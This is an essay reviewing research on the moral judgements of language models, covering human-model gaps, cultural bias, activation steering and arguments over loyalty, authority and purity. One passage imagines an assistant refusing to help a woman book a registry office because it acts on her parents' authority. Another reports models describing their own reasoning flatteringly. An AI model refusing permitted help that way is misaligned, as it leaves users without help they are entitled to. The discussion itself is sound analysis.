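Ratings don't show which considerations led to them. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared reasons as well as verdicts. It used a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each reply gives a verdict and a reason. One poster, for example, could afford to pay for his brother's graduate school but had two children to support. Some replies might say that family comes first, and others that he owes more to his children.

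The researchers had a language model rewrite each post in neutral terms, so that the models they tested would be less likely to recognise it or side with the narrator. They kept only the 7.2% of posts whose rewritten version never looked like something from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma. Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had.

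For each dilemma, Russo and colleagues measured the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that found the conduct acceptable. The gap averaged 25 percentage points for GPT models and 28 for Claude models. Combining answers from all the models reduced it to 22. Asking models to answer as forum members of a particular age and gender produced a gap of about 28 points.

The models agreed less with people on dilemmas where people disagreed more with each other. In the most evenly divided dilemmas, the gap was about 34 points for GPT models and 30 for the combined answers. Some of this is arithmetic, because a model that always repeats the majority's verdict is off by at most 10 points when at least nine people in ten agree, but by 40 to 50 points when people split between 60–40 and 50–50. The models' gaps were smaller than that, so they must have varied their verdicts a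 little.

The comparison is also between one model and many people. A single forum member who judged the same dilemma 32 times would probably repeat himself too, so the result doesn't show that a model is more rigid than a person. It does suggest that if millions of people take their dilemmas to the same model, they will hear a narrower range of advice than they would from one another.

To compare the reasons people and models gave, Russo and colleagues used software to extract 3,783 different expressions of value from their answers. They reduced these to 60 values using clustering, a language model and five human annotators. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models.

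| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| Harmony | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Integrity | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Justice | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| All of the group's own top ten | 81.6% | 35.2% |

The tenth value on the models' list was responsibility, while on people's it was freedom. Both groups therefore favour much the same values, but models rely on them far more heavily. Russo and colleagues also measured the variety of values mentioned for each dilemma by calculating their entropy, which is 0 when every mention is of the same value and 1 when all values are mentioned equally often. It averaged 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models.

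This narrowing differs from the one Kirgis found. Loyalty, authority and purity are missing from both people's and models' top ten values. Compared with people, models most underused inclusivity, convenience, communication, protection and prosperity, with consideration and child welfare further down the list. Care made up a much larger share of models' mentions than of people's, yet models underused several values that concern looking after someone in particular. They may be naming care in general where a person would name a more specific value, such as child welfare.

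The sizes of these shortfalls are uncertain. The paper's table lists them as 7% to 41%, and its text gives slightly different figures for some values, such as 17% instead of 15.8% for communication. The overall shares imply much larger differences. Values outside the top ten make up about 65% of people's mentions and 18% of models', so their share is about three and a half times as large among people. The reported shortfalls would make sense if they compare raw counts and the models named more values per answer.

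The forum's users are mostly English-speaking and comfortable discussing their private lives in public, so they don't represent people in general. A forum about conflicts between individuals is also a poor source of judgements about purity. Still, the sixty values captured something a shorter list would have missed. Dynamic Moral Profiling, which prompts models with values drawn from people's answers, narrowed the gap in verdicts when it used all sixty but not when it used only six moral foundations.

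### What models say when asked to rank the concerns

Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) took a more direct approach in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, asking eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rank the five original foundations by ethical importance. All eight put purity last. Five of the models gave the order care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity. Claude and Meta's model put authority above loyalty, and Gemini put fairness above care.

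The models' answers did not dismiss the lower-ranked concerns. They typically credited loyalty with sustaining cooperation but noted that it can protect wrongdoers, and they treated authority as valuable only when it was legitimate. Purity often came last, on the grounds that people can use talk of contamination to stigmatise outsiders. A ranking does not show how far apart the concerns are, so purity could be last by a little or a lot. Neuman and colleagues had no human sample to compare with the models.

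They also found signs that models describe themselves in flattering terms. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg arranged moral reasoning in six stages, from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The models placed most of their own reasoning in the top two stages but spread human reasoning across all six. Models that rank care and fairness first may similarly be saying what a thoughtful assistant is supposed to say.

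The models' choices in classic dilemmas were less uniform. Seven of the eight would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but only Gemini would also push someone off a footbridge to stop it. Mistral's model declined to choose in either case. The other six objected to killing someone directly, and some to using a person as an instrument. The number of deaths is the same in both cases, so these models apply a prohibition that counting harm alone would miss. Neuman and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned the standard answers from the many texts that discuss these dilemmas.

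In another dilemma, the models had to choose which of nine people to leave out of a lifeboat. Four models left out the artist and three left out the elderly grandmother, mostly on the grounds that the person was less useful for survival. People who believe that the old are owed special respect would find usefulness a strange reason to leave her out.

### Models tested in 2026

In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in May 2026, including several released that year, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They described two people by one act each and asked the models which person was morally better. From about 1,700 choices per model, they calculated an Elo rating for each of 229 acts, some good and some bad. They also built a smaller set of 20 acts, with an extreme virtue, a minor virtue, a minor wrong and an extreme wrong for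 each moral foundation. The table shows how the ratings differed between the two sets, where rank 1 is the highest.

| Concern | Average rating, 229 acts | Average rank, 229 acts | Average rank, 20 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 994 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Fairness | 1005 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Loyalty | 1009 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Authority | 1019 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Purity | 972 | 5.0 | 3.1 |

On the full set, authority came first in eight models and purity came last in all ten. This seems to contradict the other studies' findings on authority, but the smaller set almost reverses the order, with care first in every model and authority usually last. The order changes because an average of this kind depends mainly on how good or bad the chosen acts are. In the smaller set, the worst act for care is throwing a cat across a room, and the worst for authority is a cleric's sexual abuse of children. Researchers could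 better measure how much weight a model gives a concern by comparing its ratings of people who honour the concern with its ratings of people who violate it to a similar degree.

The same study offers better evidence on disagreement. Zhang and colleagues asked 25 participants to compare ten pairs of people, each person described by two acts. In five of the pairs, one person had an extreme virtue and a minor wrong, and the other had two minor virtues. For example, one might pull a stranger and a baby from a burning car but sing a rival school's fight song, while the other enforces a rule and gives a homeless person a sandwich. In each of these five pairs, the ratings of all ten models favoured the same person. Most participants agreed with the models, but by majorities of only 56% to 72%. The sample is small, though the result fits what Russo and colleagues found with older models and far more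 dilemmas.

### Absent or outweighed

Lenient ratings could mean that a model barely distinguishes disloyalty from other faults, or that it recognises disloyalty but gives it little weight. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out which. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of seven open base models and of the version of each that its developer had trained further to follow instructions. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a text.

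For each concern, they took about 200 short scenes of the kind used in the vignettes and compared the activations these produced with those produced by other scenes:

v = (average activation for loyalty scenes) − (average activation for the other scenes)

Scaled to length 1, v is a direction inside the model that represents loyalty. The researchers then took Reddit posts that people had labelled for moral content and measured how far each post's activation pointed along that direction. If the model represents loyalty generally, posts about loyalty should score higher than a baseline of social norms, even though the researchers never used the posts to find the direction.

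All seven base models had learned to distinguish the five foundations before anyone trained them as assistants, though the differences were modest. Authority was the most distinct, with a median separation of 0.39 standard deviations, and loyalty the least, with 0.24. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen authority post would score above a randomly chosen baseline text about 61% of the time, and a loyalty post about 57%, compared with 50% by chance.

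Yu and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect answers. While a model answered the MFQ-2, they added a multiple of the direction to its activations:

new activation = old activation + α × v

Steering with a positive α should raise the model's score for a concern, and a negative α should lower it. Across 14 models and five foundations, scores changed this way in 68 of the 70 combinations, roughly in proportion to α. Steering a model towards the binding concerns also made it describe its politics as more conservative, as one would expect from studies of people. A finer analysis broke the directions into smaller components. In one model, the direction for care split into components for physical suffering and for emotional distress.

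These results make it unlikely that language models lack the concept of loyalty. When a model judges a disloyal employee leniently, more plausibly other considerations outweigh loyalty or the model responds to it weakly. But only one model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, appears in both this study and Kirgis's, and Kirgis found Meta's models fairly close to the American ratings. Nobody has looked for the loyalty direction in the OpenAI models that were the most lenient. Yu and colleagues looked only for the five foundations, so their results don't show whether models represent promises or a daughter's duty to her father as distinct concerns.

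The researchers take the separate directions as support for the view that morality has several foundations, against Schein and Gray's view that all wrongs are perceived harms. That conclusion seems too strong, because someone who condemns betrayal and cruelty only for the harm can still tell them apart. People write about the two in different words, and a model that learns from their texts will represent them differently.

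None of these studies isolates RLHF as the cause of what models leave out. Most tested finished models, which combine the effects of several kinds of training. Yu and colleagues compared models before and after further training, but that training had several parts, and its effects varied. Care became more distinct in the smaller Llama model and purity in Mistral's model, while all five foundations became less distinct in the smallest Qwen model. A better test would be to train copies of one base model on the same example answers, use RLHF on only some of the copies, and give all of them the same vignettes.

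### Do the tests measure anything stable?

All these comparisons assume that a model's answers reveal something lasting about it. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) found support for this in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*. They gave vignettes to six models, repeated the test, and found that, with a few exceptions, the models' moral profiles were stable over time and similar to one another. But a model's answers can be stable over time and still depend on how the question is worded.

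Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models the older Moral Foundations Questionnaire and two questionnaires on sexism and racism. When they reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as the 150 people who answered both versions. Changing a colon to a question mark at the end of the prompt also made little difference. But when they listed the answers in reverse order, many models changed their responses. One small model kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

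Sensitivity to the order of the ratings casts doubt on any single score, but less on Kirgis's main finding. If models simply tended to choose whichever ratings came first, they would rate every concern too high or every concern too low. They would be too severe about care and too lenient about loyalty only if order affected mild and serious acts differently.

A more serious problem is that questionnaire scores may not predict behaviour. Jung and colleagues also asked the models for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance to a manager. Another language model judged whether the advice upheld the moral concern being tested. If the questionnaires work, models that score high on a concern should give advice that favours it. But across the three questionnaires, the correlations between scores and behaviour were weak or negative. For sexism and racism,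 models with better scores tended to behave worse, perhaps because safety training is triggered by blunt questions about women or black people but not by a request for a reference letter.

The evidence against the moral questionnaire is weaker than the evidence about order. Only 16 models could be compared, and with that few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison could therefore easily have missed a moderate link between questionnaire scores and advice. Models' scores on different tests were related in the ways that psychologists would expect from people, which counts in the questionnaires' favour, but those correlations were also all below 0.5, so the small sample weakens that result too.

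The doubt extends to steering, because Yu and colleagues measured its effects with questionnaires. They showed that adding the loyalty direction changes how a model answers questions about loyalty, but they did not show that it changes the advice a nurse would get. The Reddit dilemmas are closer to real use, but the researchers still asked for a verdict, and people who want advice may not ask for one. Jung and colleagues recommend tests that resemble the tasks models perform but still draw on psychological theory. For loyalty, such a test could give a model several versions of the nurse's question, changing only how long the nurse has known her colleague and what she has promised her, and record whether the advice changes.

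## What models miss across cultures

Most of the human samples in these comparisons came from the US. A model that judges disloyalty more leniently than Americans do might be even further from people in Cairo and closer to people in Tokyo. To find out, researchers first need to know how people's moral concerns differ between countries.

### How people's moral profiles differ

Atari and colleagues gave the MFQ-2, the 36-item questionnaire on six moral concerns, to 3,902 people in 19 countries. The table shows the national averages for five of these countries, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last two columns, calculated from the others, compare purity with each country's general level.

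| Country | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Average of the six | Purity minus that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 | 4.18 | 0.0 |
| Nigeria | 4.32 | 2.90 | 4.14 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 3.80 | 3.91 | −0.1 |
| Mexico | 3.77 | 2.87 | 3.80 | 3.78 | 3.94 | 2.81 | 3.50 | −0.7 |
| Ireland | 4.01 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 | 3.33 | −0.8 |
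| Japan | 3.03 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 2.73 | −0.1 |

Egyptians score far higher than the Irish on loyalty and purity, and they also score higher on care. More generally, the more a society's culture differs from that of the US, the higher its people tend to score on all six concerns, with correlations from 0.15 for authority to 0.43 for purity. These self-reports contradict the idea that the West values care while other societies value loyalty and purity instead.

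Some of these differences may come from how people answer questionnaires. In some countries people readily agree with statements, and in others they keep to the middle of the scale. Japan has the lowest average of the 19 countries on every concern except purity. This could mean that Japanese people care less about those concerns or that they choose high ratings less often. Comparing each country's purity score with its other scores removes most of the effect of such habits, and large differences remain. Egyptians rate purity about as highly as the other concerns, while the Irish rate it much lower.

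The concerns also group differently across countries. In Ireland and New Zealand, care and equality formed one cluster and the other four concerns formed another, much as in the US. In Peru, equality clustered with purity, and in the other 16 countries all six concerns formed a single cluster. A model that learned from American texts that egalitarians seldom worry about purity would be wrong about many Peruvians.

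Purity is closely tied to religion. Muslims in the 19 countries averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45. Purity was also the best of the six concerns at predicting how religious someone was, but it predicted conservative politics only weakly. Equality and authority predicted politics much better, with people who valued equality leaning left and people who valued authority leaning right. Atari and colleagues calculated these links from all the countries together, so the results don't show that purity relates to politics in the same way in Egypt as in France.

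People in different countries may agree more about what is wrong with an act than about how much that matters. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compared norms for ordinary behaviour in 90 societies. People largely agreed on which behaviours were vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense, but those in societies with a more individualistic morality tolerated vulgarity more and inconsiderate behaviour less. A model might therefore learn from almost any country's texts that an act is vulgar, but not how seriously people elsewhere take vulgarity. The same may be true of other concerns.

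### A model's own judgement and its estimate of other people's

Researchers who compare models with people around the world have studied both models' own moral judgements and their predictions of other people's. A judgement is the model's own only in the limited sense that it isn't presented as anyone else's view. For example, a model can be asked whether it is wrong to disobey one's father, or how the average Egyptian would answer that question. The two tasks are easy to confuse, but a model might predict Egyptians' answers accurately and still give advice very different from what most Egyptians would give.

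Errors in the two tasks also have different consequences. A model's own judgements influence the advice it gives everyone. Its estimates matter when a researcher uses a model in place of a survey, or when an assistant tries to adapt its advice to a user's background. Asking a model to answer as an Egyptian would is also estimation, because researchers score its answers against those of real Egyptians.

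### Estimating what a people believes

The largest test of estimation is *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari, 2026), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries who had answered the MFQ-2. The researchers adjusted these data to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They then asked several versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would rate each statement. They repeated every question ten times and collected 103,680 responses, which implies six model versions, given 36 statements and 48 countries.

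To measure how far an estimated profile was from the real one, they used the Euclidean distance across the six concerns:

distance = √[(error on care)² + (error on equality)² + … + (error on purity)²]

A model that is wrong by 0.3 on five concerns and by 1 on purity has a distance of 1.20, almost the same as the 1.22 for a model that is wrong by 0.5 on all six. The distance measures how wrong a profile is overall but not which concerns are wrong or in which direction, so the researchers also compared the concerns one by one.

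The models' estimates were furthest off for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of Western countries such as the US, Canada and Australia, and to underestimate those of countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. For Western countries, they mainly overestimated concern for care and authority. They underestimated concern for equality and purity in most countries, especially less Westernised ones. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Zewail says the models portray less-WEIRD nations as less morally concerned than they are.

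These errors don't follow the division between individualizing and binding concerns. The models overestimated the importance of authority, a binding concern, to Westerners, and underestimated the importance of equality, an individualizing concern, almost everywhere. The overestimates of authority are compatible with the finding that models rate disobedience more leniently than Americans do, because a model can overestimate how much Americans respect authority while giving authority little weight in its own judgements.

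The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations. In a separate check, the researchers replaced moral foundations theory with morality-as-cooperation, which derives seven moral rules from problems of cooperation. With data from 63 countries in 29 languages, they again found large errors for non-Western populations. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on English or on one list of moral concerns. Tests of Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro also suggest that it isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

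It is less clear that the models represent non-Western people as less moral, as the word "stereotyping" suggests. A model that gave every country an average purity score of 3.5 would overestimate Ireland by about 1.0 and underestimate Egypt by about 0.7, without distinguishing between them at all. Since non-Western countries tend to score higher on the MFQ-2, any model that ignores a country's name will tend to underestimate them relative to Western ones. Neither check rules out this explanation. One could test it by checking whether a model's estimates put the countries in roughly the right order. Ignoring differences between countries would still be a serious failure in a model that someone uses instead of a survey, but it would need a different remedy from stereotyping.

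The human data may also be unrepresentative, since people who answer online surveys may be better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than others in their country. If that makes them less traditional, the models would underestimate the whole population's concern for purity by even more. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may be more accurate about Morocco.

Atari, who co-wrote the study, attributes the pattern to biases in the training text and to the later training, often reliant on Western raters, that makes models acceptable as chatbots. Comparing finished models cannot separate these causes. He also suggests that estimates may be more accurate for countries with greater press freedom, which would make sense if freer countries publish more of what their people think.

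### Asking in another language

If a model learned Arabic mainly from texts by Arabic speakers, it might also pick up their values, and asking it questions in Arabic would then be enough to bring out those values. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, tested this idea on models' own judgements. Four models answered the MFQ-2 in eight languages, 100 times in each. Aksoy classed English, French, Spanish and Russian as WEIRD languages and Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese as non-WEIRD, although many Spanish speakers, for instance, live in countries that fit the label poorly.

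The models' answers varied with language for every concern, and Aksoy concludes that the models do not simply impose English norms on other languages. But a model's answers can vary with language without resembling those of the language's speakers. All four models scored higher on care, loyalty and purity in the WEIRD languages than in the others. GPT-4o-mini, for example, averaged 3.47 on purity in the WEIRD languages and 3.21 in the rest.

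For purity, the models appear to have this difference backwards. In the national averages that Atari and colleagues published, four Arabic-speaking countries average 3.96 on purity and Japan 2.63, or 3.3 when the two languages are weighted equally. The same calculation gives an average of 2.9 across French (France), Spanish (five Latin American countries), Russian (Russia) and English (Ireland and New Zealand). For loyalty, people show the same pattern as the models, with 3.4 for Arabic and Japanese and 3.7 for the four WEIRD languages, because Japan's low score outweighs the high Arabic ones. This rough comparison leaves out Chinese and Farsi, but it suggests that the models got some differences between the groups right and reversed others.

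Aksoy also compared the models with 100 people for each of six languages. The two GPT models were closest to people overall, and their loyalty scores did not differ significantly from the human ones. Their care scores were much further from the human scores. In the WEIRD languages, GPT-4o-mini averaged 4.64 on care and GPT-3.5 averaged 4.70, both higher than any of the 19 national averages. The models' answers were closest to people's in English and varied more in Arabic and Japanese.

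A larger comparison, *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026), used 13 questions that appear in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, two long-running surveys of values in many countries. The questions ask whether acts such as cheating on taxes or getting divorced can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). GPT-4o-mini answered each question ten times in every language the surveys had used. For countries with several languages, the researchers weighted the answers by each language's share of the questionnaires, which for Nigeria meant 55% English, 28% Hausa, 14% Yoruba and 3% Igbo.

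The model's answers varied by language, but they matched people best in English-speaking and Western European countries and less well elsewhere. Vicario and colleagues then measured how far apart countries were from one another:

distance(A, B) = √[average over the questions of (A's score − B's score)²]

If people in country A rate divorce 8 and people in country B rate it 3, the two countries are 5 points apart. If the model answers 8 in A's language and 7 in B's, the distance shrinks to 1. Distances between WEIRD and other countries tended to shrink in this way. Distances within each group changed little or grew slightly, except between countries that share a language. The size and direction of the change depended on the kind of act.

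| Kind of act | Examples | The model's answers compared with people's |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of civic duty | Cheating on taxes, accepting bribes | Much stricter, with near-universal condemnation |
| Personal and bioethical matters | Divorce, abortion, homosexuality, euthanasia | Clustered around values typical of WEIRD countries |
| Public and social order | Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting outside WEIRD countries, mixed within them |
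| Political violence | A single question | Generally more accepting, with larger differences between countries |

The shrinking distances came mostly from the personal and bioethical questions, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the change on those questions. One passage describes the model as more restrictive than people outside WEIRD countries. But WEIRD populations accept these acts more than others do, so a model whose answers cluster around WEIRD values should be more permissive than most other populations. The more permissive reading fits the rest of the analysis better.

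Changing the language cannot restore differences between nations that share it. Everyone surveyed in a dozen Latin American countries and territories answered in Spanish, so the model's scores are the same for each place. Yet Peruvians average 3.00 for purity on the MFQ-2, while Chileans average 2.54. Vicario and colleagues tested only one model, from 2024, and asked nothing about loyalty to friends or duties to parents. Within those limits, their results indicate that a model can be fluent in a language without reproducing its speakers' moral views.

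A model's answers don't necessarily reflect the values of the country where it was made. Haslett and colleagues compared ten Chinese-made and ten American-made models with people from both countries, using the MFQ-2 and the World Values Survey. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking the questions in Chinese reduced the difference only slightly.

### Giving the model a country's name

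A user or developer can also name a country, by telling the model to answer as someone from Japan would, for example. Researchers call this cultural prompting. An evaluation covering 107 countries, cited in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), found that cultural prompting reduced bias for about 71–81% of them but not for the rest.

Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, used cultural prompting with six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta in the US, Mistral in France and Alibaba in China each made two of them, one small and one large. Each model answered the MFQ-2 fifty times for each of 19 countries, and Münker compared the results with the averages from Atari and colleagues.

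Naming a different country affected some models' answers much more than others'. It made a statistically significant difference to 34 of the 36 items in the small Qwen model, 21 in the small Llama model and only 2 in the small Mistral model. Münker concludes that models flatten moral diversity, which is a fair description of the Mistral model but less so of the Qwen model. The test detects only whether answers changed, so even a significant change may be mistaken.

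Münker therefore also measured how close each model came to the human averages. The small Qwen model was closest overall, with a distance of 0.82, compared with 1.14 for the larger Qwen model. The larger Mistral model was much closer than the smaller one, at 1.04 against 3.49, so size alone doesn't explain accuracy. The distances are useful for ranking the models but difficult to interpret as points on the questionnaire's scale, because one of them is 4.34 and two answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4.

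Models were generally close to people in European countries such as Belgium, but the small Qwen model also did well for South Africa and the large one for Nigeria, so the results do not divide simply into West and non-West. Every model matched Japan poorly. People in Japan also gave the lowest ratings on most concerns, so the models may have failed to reproduce a Japanese style of answering in addition to Japanese values.

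Even accurate national averages would only partly help an assistant advise one person. Purity is the concern most closely linked to cultural distance from the US, yet even its scores vary more among people within a country than between national averages. The 19 national averages have a standard deviation of about 0.54, compared with about 0.8 for individual scores within a typical country. An Irish user one standard deviation above her country's average would score 3.44 on purity, higher than the average South African. A model that played down purity in its advice only because she is Irish would underestimate how much it matters to her.

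### How much depends on the question format

Small changes to a question can alter a model's moral answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models responded differently when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that the way earlier studies presented options biased the results, and that those studies' conclusions about models' moral judgements are not valid.

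Aksoy's 100 repetitions in each language measure how much a model's answers vary when the wording stays the same, but not how much they would change with different wording. The instructions were also unusual in barring the models from using words such as "however" and from writing negative sentences about the subject. A small gap between two languages, such as GPT-4o-mini's 3.67 and 3.60 on loyalty, could easily come from how an instruction or label was translated. Vicario and colleagues used the surveys' original questions, but they had to add numbers to some response scales and translate the added text into each language. Languages with similar answers did not clearly belong to the same linguistic families, as might happen if accidents of wording caused part of the variation.

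A format effect that is the same for every country cannot by itself explain why a model changes its answers correctly for one country and not for another. But if the format makes a model give the rating 4 too often, its estimates will be too similar across countries, even if it has learned how they differ, and it will seem to underestimate the countries with the highest scores. Format could therefore produce part of the pattern that Zewail's team interpreted as stereotyping.

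The better match for Western countries is the most secure of these findings, because it recurs across different questions and methods. The team found it with two moral questionnaires and in several languages, and Vicario and colleagues found it with questions about whether acts are justified. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) compared 20 models with the World Values Survey in 55 countries and with Pew Research Center surveys in 39. It scored the models both by the probabilities they gave to possible answers and by the ratings they produced. The best models matched the survey answers closely overall, but a clear gap remained between Western and non-Western regions. Changing a label is unlikely to explain all of these results.

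GPT-4o-mini condemned bribery and tax fraud almost universally, in dozens of languages, so labels seem unlikely to explain that result either. Claims about one concern in one model are much less secure, especially when they rely on differences of a tenth of a point, and so are rankings of models by cultural accuracy. Researchers could make such claims more reliable by asking each question in several formats and reporting only the differences between countries that appear in every format.

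### Concerns that imported questionnaires cannot detect

A model could match a country's averages on all six concerns in the MFQ-2 and still miss something its people consider important. The questionnaire uses items chosen to work in the same way in many countries. That makes comparison possible, but it tends to exclude a concern that only one culture recognises.

In *Foundations of morality in Iran*, Atari, Graham and Dehghani (2020) tested the older questionnaire in Iran, then built a second account of moral values from Iranians' own ideas. It included *qeirat*, which is protectiveness towards female relatives and romantic partners, the wider family and the country. A loyalty item about one's country covers a small part of this, but the MFQ-2 has no item on whether a man should defend his sister's honour. A model could therefore reproduce Iran's loyalty score exactly and still give an Iranian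 user advice that takes no account of *qeirat*. Someone who thinks *qeirat* restricts women unfairly would also need a model that can recognise it.

Filial piety, a central duty in Confucian ethics, requires children to support and respect their parents and to honour them after death. Moral foundations theory can divide this between care, authority and perhaps purity, but even together these concerns don't capture a duty owed specifically to one's own parents. Two people can have the same scores for all three while only one thinks a son should give up a job abroad to look after his mother. Dolan warns that a mental health chatbot trained on Western norms may similarly put a user's personal boundaries before loyalty to family, which could conflict with the values of many East Asian users.

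Researchers would have to start with local cases to detect such an omission. They could ask people in Seoul or Tehran which family conflicts they find morally difficult, have them judge several answers, and then give the same conflicts to a model. As with the nurse's question, they could change one detail at a time, such as whether the son has siblings nearby or what he promised his father. If people's judgements change with those details but the model's advice doesn't, the model is missing part of what those people mean by a duty to parents, even if it scores well on care and authority.

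## Whether AI systems should learn the missing concerns

Tests can show that a model differs from some group of people, for example by being lenient about disloyalty or unaware of *qeirat*. Whether that difference is a fault is a moral question, and most research does not address it. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluations of AI moral reasoning, comparatively little work deals with normative ethics, the study of how people ought to act. Kirgis asks whether perfect agreement with a human baseline should be the goal at all, and thinks developers have given the question too little attention.

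### From an average to a target

Suppose Americans on average rate the wrongness of a disloyal joke as 2 out of 4, and a model rates it as 1. We need a further premise to conclude that the model ought to rate the joke higher, because of the gap between facts and values that Spizzirri emphasises.

If the model was estimating American opinion, its answer is wrong, but a model that gives advice is not making such an estimate.

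Another argument is that average opinion is good evidence of what is right. An old result about majority voting shows when this would be true. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of judging correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. People brought up with the same customs don't judge independently, so they can all make the same mistake. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, points out that many serious injustices seemed acceptable to people at the time, and warns against tying AI too closely to present morality.

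A third premise is that people are entitled to have the systems that advise or govern them reflect their views. This is a claim about legitimacy and needs its own argument. The premise also leaves open whose views an average of people's views represents, since averaging hides disagreement.

How closely a model matches average opinion is therefore not in itself a measure of its success. The comparison is still useful because it can reveal a moral leaning that nobody chose deliberately and that the developer should be able to defend. Kirgis values such studies mainly for their transparency, since people will treat models as moral agents whether or not they are.

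### Understanding, respecting and acting on a concern

A woman of 26 wants to marry a man of another faith. Her parents forbid it, and she asks an AI assistant whether to defy them. The assistant could do three different things with parental authority:

- It could understand the concern, and so explain what her defiance would mean to her parents and how they might react.
- It could respect the concern in people who hold it, by treating any duty she feels towards her parents as a real reason and looking for options that honour it.
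- It could act on the concern itself, by counting her parents' wishes as a reason for her to obey, whatever she thinks.

If she says she could not bear to shame her father, an assistant that respects authority in this sense might suggest waiting a year or asking an uncle to mediate. If she says her parents have no say in whom she marries, the assistant would give their authority no weight, though it would still need to understand how they might react. An assistant that acted on parental authority would urge her to obey in both cases, and might even refuse to help her book a registry office.

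Few people would object to AI systems understanding binding concerns, such as loyalty and authority. Someone who thinks that parents have no authority over adult children should still want an assistant to notice when a family's talk of honour suggests that a woman is in danger. A system that understands loyalty can also write more manipulative appeals to it, but most of the dispute is about whether systems should respect binding concerns and act on them.

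### Arguments for inclusion

Gabriel's argument from legitimacy runs roughly as follows:

1. People hold many reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value.
2. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could probably not persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone.
3. Building AI on a single moral doctrine therefore imposes that doctrine on people who reject it.
4. With a powerful technology, such imposition could become a form of domination.

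Leaving out the binding concerns looks like an imposition of this kind. Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When Morality Opposes Justice*, argue that American liberals base their morality mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives use all five foundations. On their account, justice makes up half of morality for liberals but a fifth for conservatives, and liberals do not recognise many conservative concerns as moral. A system that learned only care and fairness would adopt one side's view of what morality includes.

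However, a system that acted on purity would impose it on everyone who rejects it. The argument from legitimacy supports giving people with binding concerns a fair say in how AI systems treat them, but it does not show that the systems should adopt those concerns. Its third step is also weaker when a system gives advice that a user can ignore than when it decides who gets a hospital bed.

The argument from accuracy is that an assistant should help people according to their own values. Many people value loyalty, authority or purity, so an assistant that overlooks those concerns will misjudge what would help them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a person's values can take priority over an immediate request. A woman who wants to keep her family together may ask only for a list of wedding venues, but that wish affects which venue would suit her.

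The main difficulty for this argument is that people's values can adapt to bad circumstances. A woman whose family has always told her that her wishes count for little may sincerely say that she wants to obey them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that oppressive norms can shape preferences against a person's interests, so acting on her stated values may not benefit her. But an assistant can rarely tell from a few messages whether she has adapted to her circumstances or holds a considered conviction, and a wish for independence also comes partly from upbringing. The assistant could ask what she would choose if her parents were certain to forgive her, which would help her examine the value without overruling it.

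Both arguments support respecting binding concerns, but to support acting on them, one has to argue that they contain moral insight. *Views of the Weird*, Christianity Today's review of a book by Haidt, reports his view that societies need all the moral concerns to run effectively and harmoniously. Gabriel makes the related point that shared values help communities cooperate and stay stable. His candidates for what AI should align with include an ethic of mutual recognition and collective bonds, which resembles the southern African idea of *Ubuntu*, that a person is a person through other persons. An observer who counts only injuries to individuals may miss what people lose when a village stops burying its dead together.

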